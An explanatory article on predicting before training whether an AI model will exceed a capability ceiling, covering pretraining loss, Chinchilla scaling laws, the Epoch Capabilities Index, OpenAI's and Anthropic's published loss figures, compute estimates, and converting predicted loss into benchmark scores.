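# Predicting before training whether an AI model will exceed a capability ceiling

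## What a forecast before training has to predict

A capability ceiling is a stated level of ability, measured in a stated way, that no trained AI model is to exceed. Developers can set one for themselves or agree on one with competitors, and a government can impose one. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by how well the models predict text, and should build shared safety standards on that measure. His plan includes "common limits", which developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and described the measure's strengths and weaknesses.

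The surest way to measure a model's capability is to train the model and test it, but by then a model that scores too high has already broken the ceiling. The developer's staff can use it, a thief can copy it, and the company has a strong reason to seek a return on the money it spent. To keep to a ceiling, a developer needs to forecast the finished model's capability before training starts, or while someone can still stop it.

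### How developers make a model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training run is the process of producing one model, from the first update of its weights to the finished system. It has two main stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pachocki describes this stage as training a compressor, which is equivalent because a model that predicts text well can be used to store it in few bits, by giving likely tokens short codes. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user types but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training covers everything after that. Its largest part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with scored answers and each update makes the better-scoring attempts more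 likely. Kaplan describes this stage as teaching a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

A model can become more capable after training ends, even though its weights no longer change. A user can let it write out long reasoning (also called thinking) before it answers, and can connect it to a web browser or a computer on which it runs code. The program that connects a model to its tools and calls it repeatedly is called a scaffold. With a good scaffold and room for long reasoning, the same weights can do things they can't do in a bare chat window.

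Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training uses, counted in FLOP. Pretraining compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses this approximation, as does most of the field. The developer chooses N, D and the recipe (the architecture, data mixture, optimizer and schedule) before the run, so the forecast has to start from them. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI development, pretraining took 90 to 99% of all training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers have since come to rely heavily on post-training,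 which can use a lot of compute and adds ability of its own.

Pretraining loss is the average error of a pretrained model in predicting text that it did not train on. For a held-out text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. Another name for the same quantity is log-perplexity, and perplexity itself is e raised to the loss. Suppose a model gave every correct token a probability of one half. Its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, so it would be as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

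A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published figures cover 13 models on one fixed dataset from the company's own code. Code is more regular than prose, so the loss on prose would be different. Loss per token also depends on how the text is cut into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This makes each token easier to predict, which lowers the loss per token with no difference in ability. Developers can correct for this, for example by counting per character, but the rule has to specify the correction.

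A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Benchmarks have a limited range. A weak model and a very weak one both score near 0%, or near 25% if the questions have four options and wrong answers aren't penalized, while a strong model and a very strong one both score near 100%. Once the leading models all score near the top of the range, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them.

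A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, which researchers can test like a finished model. Schaeffer and colleagues tested eight checkpoints of each model in Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. This gave them 64 data points across a wide range of training compute.

### From planned compute to ability in the world

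A capability ceiling is meant to limit what an AI system can do in the world, but before training the developer knows only the planned compute and recipe. Forecasting one from the other takes four predictions, each of which introduces error. The developer has to predict the pretraining loss from the compute and recipe, the base model's benchmark scores from the loss, the scores of the post-trained system with its tools from the base model's scores, and then, from those, get some idea of what people could do with the system outside a test.

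The step from compute to loss is the most predictable. Researchers fit a formula to small runs and extend it to the large one, and the large run's loss tends to follow it. Patel (2026), summarizing work on forecasts of model performance, calls the loss "wonderfully smooth" but notes that it is only weakly tied to the abilities people care about, and that two models with nearly the same loss may perform very differently on a given task. Schaeffer and colleagues found a specific reason for this in multiple-choice tests. Whether a model picks the right option depends both on the probability it gives that option and on how the remaining probability is spread among the wrong options offered, and the loss carries no information about that spread.

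In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities once OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches the range of about 0.68 to 0.7, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a remark by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

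A forecast also has to account for post-training. Mowshowitz noticed that on OpenAI's own curve, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same pretraining loss, though they are almost three years apart and clearly different to anyone who has used both. He thinks OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The held-out dataset is small, and some of the flatness could be a measurement artifact, but a forecast based only on pretraining loss would have predicted almost no progress during a period when the models improved a great deal.

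The last link, from benchmark scores to real-world effects, has the least evidence behind it. Benchmark tasks are usually short and well specified, with checkable answers. Real-world work often has none of those properties, and people adapt to a system's weaknesses. No formula connects a benchmark score to, for example, the damage a criminal could do with the system.

If the forecast of the loss has a standard error s, and the curve from loss to score has slope k at that point, the loss contributes an error of about k × s to the score. The curve also has its own scatter, t, because models with equal loss do not get equal scores. If the two errors are independent, the total is √(k²s² + t²), which becomes the starting error for the next link. For example, with invented but plausible errors of 2 percentage points from the loss and 5 from the scatter, the total is 5.4 points. Halving the error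 in the loss might take many extra test runs, but would only reduce the total to 5.1 points. A better forecast of the loss may therefore do little to improve the forecast of ability when most of the error comes from the scatter.

Assuming that the two errors are independent is also optimistic. An improved recipe could both lower the loss more than expected and help the model gain more than expected from post-training. Both errors would then make the model more capable than forecast, bringing it closer to the ceiling or past it.

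### When a developer can still act

There are three points at which a developer can decide something.

Before the run, the developer can still make the model smaller, change the training recipe or not start at all, and has spent resources only on planning and a few small test runs. But a forecast made at this point has to rely on extrapolation alone for every step from the training plan to the finished model's capabilities.

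During the run, developers can use checkpoints to measure part of what they would otherwise have to extrapolate. They know the loss so far, and testers can run benchmarks on the partly trained model. But some of the money has already been spent, and stopping means writing it off. Post-training has to count as part of the run, because a base model well below the ceiling may cross it in the last weeks of reinforcement learning.

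After the training run and before use, testers can measure the finished system's scores instead of predicting them. If the scores are too high, the developer can lock the model away, delete it or release it with restrictions, but none of these options prevents a model above the ceiling from being trained. Pachocki's proposal, as Davidmanheim quotes it, includes shared norms for evaluating a new model by the time of its first use and common limits that developers do not cross. Good testing is enough to meet the norms, but keeping to the limits requires a forecast before training.

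A forecast also has to account for improvements made after the training run. Someone may write a better scaffold six months later, and the same weights will then score higher than they did in the original test.

### A question that someone can settle

No result can settle a forecast that the next model will be "human-level", because the forecast doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much time they get. Current systems beat specialists at some tasks and fail at others that a child can do, so an optimist and a sceptic can look at the same finished model and both say that they were right. A ceiling at "human level" has the same defect, because a developer who wants to go ahead will always find a human task at which the model is still bad.

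A forecast could, for example, give the probability that the post-trained system from this run, with web access, a machine for running code and at most 100,000 tokens of thinking per problem, will score more than 180 on the Epoch Capabilities Index as Epoch AI publishes it on July 1, 2027. This wording is cumbersome, but it lets anyone check the outcome on July 2.

The index measures capability, and 180 is the threshold. The forecast also has to specify the system, because "the model" could mean a base model, the same model after post-training, or the post-trained model with tools. These can score differently, so a developer could report whichever one stays under the limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Ivanov estimates how much this matters. Among reasoning models with openly available weights, scores on the index rose over time even when Ivanov held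 the loss of the base model fixed. They rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval 35 to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a limit on the base model would miss about half of the progress.

The date is there because tools improve and because the index itself changes.

The forecast also has to be a probability rather than a yes or no. A forecaster who thinks there is a 2% chance of exceeding 180 and one who thinks there is a 45% chance would both answer "no", but a sensible developer would treat the two cases very differently. Forecasters often give a prediction interval, which Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, explains as a statement that a future measurement will lie in a certain band with a certain probability. One can use such an interval to work out the chance of exceeding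 a ceiling. If the central forecast is 172 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance of a score above 180 is about 5%. If the standard deviation is 8 points instead, the chance is 16%.

Recht complains that people build nearly all such intervals by assuming a bell curve, estimating its width and going out two standard deviations each way. This is risky for a ceiling because the upper tail matters most, and that is where a forecaster has the fewest past cases to check the assumption against.

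### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index (ECI for short) exists because single benchmarks saturate too fast to follow progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method, which borrows from item response theory, a branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. In school testing each question usually has its own difficulty. Here the unit is the whole benchmark. Every model m has a capability C, every benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and

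expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI says the current index draws on 41 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests together.

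Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles. The last row below comes from putting 180 into the formula, not from Epoch.

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
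|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 180 | about 94% | over 99.9% |

In the middle of this range, a forecaster who expects 140 when the truth is 150 will miss the WeirdML score by 20 percentage points and the ARC-AGI score by 47. At 180 neither benchmark is much use. To tell a model at 178 from one at 182, testers need benchmarks with a difficulty near 180, and while the ceiling lies above every existing model, no model does well on those benchmarks yet. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, and that its estimates for them are the least certain, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. The scale is therefore least well calibrated around the ceiling when the forecaster has to use it.

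Epoch gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A model that far exceeded the ceiling and scored above 90% on nearly every test would therefore have no ECI until someone built harder tests.

The numbers on the scale are a convention. The formula uses only the slope multiplied by C − D, so the predictions stay the same if one adds a constant to every capability and difficulty, or doubles them all and halves the slopes. The original paper fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande at zero, and GPT-5 came out at about 2.65. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that it may revisit those two points. Because the fit uses all the data together, new results can also shift the scores of models whose own results have not changed. An unchanged model could be under a ceiling in March and over it in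 June. A rule based on the index would have to name a version and freeze the data.

Every score is also uncertain. Epoch AI reports the average of the plausible values and a 90% credible interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the ceiling were 157, Gemini 3 Pro would be under it by the average but might exceed it by the upper end of the interval, so the rule has to specify which of the two counts. This uncertainty remains even after the model is trained and tested, and a forecast adds its own error.

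*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch rebuilt the statistics in 2026 to give the intervals a sounder basis. The new version cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so it first lowers perfect scores to 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the results depend on this choice. This could happen because, with a slope of 0.21, the curve reaches 99.9% about 33 points above a benchmark's difficulty and 99.99% about 44 points above it. Perfect scores belong mostly to the strongest models, which are the most relevant to a capability ceiling.

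Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is a simplification. In their data, Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the images. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. A system trained for little besides breaking into computers could therefore stay well under 180. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and one of those might work better for a ceiling meant to limit one particular danger. Anthropic also has an internal version (AECI) with many benchmarks of its own. According to a third-party reference page titled *Epoch AI*, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so a ceiling of 180 on the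 AECI is different from a ceiling of 180 on the ECI.

The more basic objection is that the index ranks models but doesn't show how much each added point matters. The spacing of the scale depends on assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. A differently shaped curve might fit the scores about as well, and it would change the gaps between models while largely preserving their order. Epoch says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. Its example is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that relation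 held, the 30 points from GPT-5 to a ceiling of 180 would mean six doublings, or tasks 64 times as long, and a model that exceeded the ceiling by 5 points would handle tasks twice as long as the ceiling was meant to allow.

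## Predicting the pretraining loss of the planned run

To forecast the pretraining loss of a large run, a developer first trains a series of small models with the recipe planned for the large one. It measures each model's loss on the same held-out text, fits a curve to the results and extrapolates to the planned size. To check the method, the developer can fit the curve without the largest of the small runs and compare the predicted loss for that run with the measured loss.

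### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known curve of this kind comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), a team at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, the larger model that the team then built on the strength of it:

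L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The team's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability among many names after "my sister's name is". The second and third terms are the extra loss from the model's limited size and limited data, respectively. Using ten times as many parameters divides the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and using ten times as many tokens divides the third by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

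Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. With a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens, the terms grow to 0.183 and 0.311 and the predicted loss is about 2.18. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the smaller run uses a hundredth of the compute. The hundredfold increase in compute from the smaller run to Chinchilla lowers the predicted loss by about 0.25. The next hundredfold increase lowers it by 0.12, because E is constant and only the other two terms shrink.

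Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered much of the original data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They also found the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow, because intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The following table applies both versions of the formula to four model sizes.

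| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.18 | 2.17 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |

In the first row, which lies within the range of the experiments, the two versions differ by 0.01. In the last row they differ by 0.10, which is more than the reduction in loss that either version predicts from the final hundredfold increase in compute. Both versions fit the small runs well, so those runs alone give a developer little help in choosing between them. If a developer relied on the refitted constants when the original ones were right, its model would be better than forecast and might exceed a ceiling the developer had expected it to stay under.

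### How well such forecasts have worked

The showcase is GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described fitting a simpler curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with the same methods and at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. C is compute, b is negative, and c does the job of E. One variable is enough if the developer has already decided how to divide any given amount of compute between parameters and tokens. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results from it, and the final loss landed very close to the curve. The held-out text was the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. (OpenAI also forecast some of GPT-4's coding scores, a harder problem.)

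That is an impressive result over a factor of 10,000, but it is one forecast, and OpenAI both made it and chose to publish it. OpenAI had also put much of the project's effort into making its training methods scale predictably, so a developer that changes its methods often, or starts a large run in a hurry, can't assume the same accuracy.

For *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) collected losses from 485 published models and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to them. Forecasts were clearly more accurate when the fit included checkpoints from the middle of the small runs as well as their final losses. They were also generally more accurate when the small models were close in size to the target, which is a problem for anyone planning a model far larger than all previous ones. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point can end with noticeably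 different losses, so several small runs are sometimes more useful than one bigger run.

Outsiders can't repeat this exercise for the leading models of 2026. Kaplan still calls loss "an excellent research tool", citing its use in forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but a chart of losses by date isn't enough to check a scaling law. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed OpenAI's new figures but asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Outsiders could then fit a curve to the earlier models and see whether the later ones lie on it.

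### Why a new recipe needs a new curve

Within one recipe, the loss changes smoothly with scale partly because it is an average over many tokens. A model may suddenly learn to close brackets correctly, but brackets are a small share of the text, so the average barely moves. Thousands of such improvements, occurring at different model sizes, add up to a smooth curve. The recipe also holds fixed everything that could bend the curve, apart from model size and data.

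The five constants apply only to that recipe. Cleaner text may lower E, because less of it is noise, and a better architecture may lower A or raise α. The Chinchilla formula also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so it isn't obvious which number to enter as N. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also changes from Chinchilla's 20. For a mixture of experts that uses an eighth of its weights at a time, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of closed models, had been assuming a ratio of 120 and now leans toward 60 (reply to backslashN, 2026, in *backslashN's Shortform*).

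Even a detail of how the small runs are set up can spoil the extrapolation. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models and relatively little on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of their disagreement with that study to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the updates to the weights smaller as a run goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the schedule to the length of each run, which gave short runs higher losses than necessary. DeepMind's own Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was trained on only 300 billion tokens, too few for its size. The Chinchilla formula gives it a loss of about 1.99, against 1.94 for Chinchilla, which is a quarter of its size and took roughly the same compute.

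Recipes keep improving, which researchers call algorithmic progress. They often express it as effective compute. If a new recipe needs a third as much compute to match the old one, its effective compute is three times as high. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) started from the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and data count for more in newer models. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

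Someone who applies last year's curve to this year's recipe therefore underestimates effective compute by a factor of about 2.8 at the central rate, or 1.8 to 5.3 across the interval. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula then predicts a loss that is 0.02 to 0.05 too high. The error is nearly always in this direction, because developers rarely adopt a recipe that makes their models worse.

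A public contest called the nanogpt speedrun isolates this kind of progress. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips as fast as they can. Because the chips and target are fixed, the record can fall only through better methods, such as a new architecture or faster code. Muon, an optimizer from the contest, has since been used to train very large models, including Kimi K2. By April 2026, AI agents had been credited with four recent contributions to the contest.

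A developer can avoid most of the error by repeating the small runs with the new recipe, but it still has to find out whether the improvement holds at full size. A change that cuts A by a tenth lowers the loss as much as using 1.36 times as many parameters, at any scale. Raising α from 0.34 to 0.35 is equivalent to using 1.7 times as many parameters in a 70-million-parameter model and 2.2 times as many in a 700-billion-parameter model. If the losses from the small runs are noisy, the developer may not be able to tell which kind of improvement it has. If it assumes the first kind when it has the second, it will again underestimate how good its large model will be.

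### The bend in OpenAI's curve

The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 show how a change in the training recipe can affect a forecast. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main ones as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for later models. It also reports OpenAI's statement that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, which is for different text and tokens.

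In their analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham plotted the losses against each model's release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the first line in February would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02 by late November, while the second line fell by about 0.12. That error of 0.10 is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

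This forecaster drew a line through release dates instead of using the scaling-law method, so the forecast's failure isn't evidence against that method. A line through release dates reflects both the quality of a company's methods and its decisions about how large a model to sell. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.876 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an unusually large model. Mowshowitz noticed that the later GPT-5.2 was back near GPT-4's level. OpenAI could evidently reach a lower loss than that of the models it was shipping, and part of the flat stretch reflects its choice not to ship such a model. An outsider who has only dates can't separate that choice from the quality of OpenAI's methods. OpenAI knew the size and recipe of every planned run and could have made a much better forecast.

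The cause of the bend matters a great deal, though, for predicting the next few years of models. One explanation is that two years of delayed work arrived at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, brought together two years of research. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied the accumulated improvements and used computing capacity it already had. The timing fits, since Spud appeared close to the breakpoint and, by outside estimates, a very large run takes three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless there is a better one, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

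If gw is right, the steep line should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Extending the line past that point would overestimate how capable later models will be. A developer might then lose money by stopping runs that would have stayed under the ceiling, but this error would not cause a model to exceed it.

AI may also be speeding up the research itself. The best evidence comes from another company, Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

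The estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method of analyzing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training, so it doesn't directly concern pretraining loss.

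METR thought that factors other than AI assistance had probably played a larger role in late 2025, and a model released in February or March 2026 would have gone through much of its development by then. This favors gw's account of how the bend began. AI assistance could still be why the loss has kept falling so fast. In that case the rate would keep rising, and even the steep line would underestimate later models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. overfeed.news also reports OpenAI's view that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. A curve fitted to earlier models could not include the effects of those advances.

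The bend might also come partly from the measurement, which uses a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the amount of code in the training mixture, and a new mixture with more code could lower the loss on OpenAI's sample without an equal improvement on other text. Mowshowitz is also concerned about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one makes fewer, longer tokens and the chart doesn't correct for this, each token became harder to predict at that point, which would hide real progress in the flat part of the curve and make the bend look sharper than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

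If the bend is a measurement artifact, a forecaster should trust neither slope. The company can check this with little compute by testing the same older models on several other fixed texts, measuring the loss per character, and seeing whether the bend is still there.

These explanations can all be partly true, but the choice between them changes the forecast. Starting from 0.76, the steep line reaches Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five to six months, while the old rate would take about three years.

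### Forecasting from compute alone

Outsiders who want to predict a model's loss usually start by estimating its training compute from what they know about the company's chips and spending. In December 2026 Kaplan gave them reason to doubt those estimates when he said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal says this was far below what outsiders had assumed. backslashN notes that many of the models used considerably less, and that the figure includes post-training.

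Nesov's estimates show how a careful outsider could misjudge training compute. Nesov had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, working partly from hardware and from what it costs to serve the models to users. After the disclosure, Nesov roughly halved the estimate of the number of chips and lowered the estimate of active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. Newer chips also calculate much faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so an estimate of operations can be far off if it assumes the wrong format. Nesov interprets the disclosure as allowing that the largest Claude models used more than 10²⁶ operations.

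Knowing a run's true compute isn't enough to predict its loss, because a better training recipe gives a lower loss for the same compute. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 raised effective compute about threefold. If Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's largest models, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to pretrain, a model at the same level would now need only about 10²⁶. A compute limit set just below 3 × 10²⁶ would have blocked the first model but would allow the second.

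The two errors can also cancel. An outsider who overestimates compute by a factor of three and underestimates the recipe's efficiency by the same factor will predict the right loss and see no reason to correct either mistake. If companies later publish their true compute, putting those figures into the outsider's old curve will predict models weaker than the real ones.

A developer can also add compute after the forecasted run. Judging from the published losses, Nesov thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue to pretrain existing base models on more text. In the Chinchilla formula, increasing a 70-billion-parameter model's training data from 1.4 trillion to 14 trillion tokens lowers its loss from 1.94 to 1.86. A forecast for a ceiling therefore has to count all the tokens that the developer will ever train the model on, including those it hasn't yet decided to add.

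## Turning predicted loss into predicted test scores

A loss forecast is of little use for judging whether a model will exceed a ceiling until someone converts the loss into a test score. Researchers have tried two methods of predicting scores. The two-step method forecasts the loss, then converts it to accuracy using a curve fitted to the losses and scores of smaller models. The direct method leaves out the loss and fits accuracy to training compute. Both methods predict the accuracy of the base model, before any post-training.

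### How an S-shaped curve magnifies a small error

Multiple-choice accuracy runs from the guessing score up to 100%, so researchers usually choose an S-shaped curve to get from loss to accuracy. Here is an invented one for a benchmark with four options per question:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(50(L − 1.955)))

L is the pretraining loss. The 0.25 is the score from guessing, 1.955 is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and 50 sets how steep the curve is.

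| Pretraining loss | Accuracy | Gain if the loss is 0.01 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2.18 | 25.0% | under 0.001 points |
| 2.00 | 32.2% | 4.0 points |
| 1.97 | 49.1% | 8.8 points |
| 1.955 | 62.5% | 9.2 points |
| 1.94 | 75.9% | 7.4 points |
| 1.85 | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

At the midpoint, an error of 0.01 in the loss moves the score by about 9 percentage points. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original Chinchilla constants give a loss of 1.94 and the refitted constants give 1.97. These losses differ by only about 1.5%, but they correspond to scores of 76% and 49%. If the ceiling on this benchmark were 60%, the choice of constants would decide whether the developer could start the run.

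The same error hardly matters near the top and bottom of the curve, but a developer that has runs only at the bottom faces a worse problem, because it can't tell where the curve turns upward. The run with a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute has a loss of about 2.18 and scores 25.0%, and every smaller run gets the same score. Many S-curves that turn upward at different losses would fit these scores.

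Such a curve also assumes that average loss is enough to predict the score on every task, and that the relation between them has this particular shape. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes both assumptions as too rigid. The first holds fairly well as long as the training data stay the same. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 million to 600 million parameters all fell on one curve per task, although some had trained on the same text several times and others on paraphrases of it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a similar pattern across model sizes and even randomized architectures, but the curve was sometimes noisy, and accuracy did not always rise as the loss fell. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on tests.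 A developer that changes its data mixture will therefore probably need a new curve from loss to score, as well as a new curve from compute to loss.

### Two-step forecasts of real models

Researchers often replace the loss on general text with a task loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to a benchmark's correct answers. Meta did this to predict the accuracy of Llama 3 405B on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team trained small models with at most 10²² FLOP, extended the trend in their task loss to the compute planned for the large model, and then used an S-curve to convert the predicted task loss into accuracy. Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, 3,800 times the limit for the small models, and the forecast was only slightly below its real score.

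This is the longest extrapolation of a benchmark score for which a developer has published the details, and the forecast was close. But two things made it easier that a developer approaching a ceiling may not have. First, Meta fitted the S-curve with its older Llama 2 models as well as the small runs. The Llama 2 models had used far more compute, so they provided data on the upper part of the curve. No developer has such models when the planned one is meant to be far better than all earlier models. Second, scores on the benchmark were already near the maximum. GPT-4 had scored 96.3% a year earlier, so a model of similar strength would probably land on the flat top of the curve, where even a poor loss forecast gives a good score forecast. The model also did slightly better than predicted, which is the dangerous direction of error for a ceiling.

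In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues give a fuller record, because they forecast scores on eight benchmarks and reported the failures too. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the task loss of these models, and an S-curve to about 1,400 pairs of task loss and accuracy from checkpoints saved during training. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets.

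Both forecasts were within 2 points of the real accuracy on four benchmarks, including MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 school and professional subjects. The average error over all eight benchmarks was about 4 points. The forecasts were worst on ARC Challenge, which Meta had predicted successfully. They were about 17% below the real accuracy for both targets, because the ladder had overestimated the task loss.

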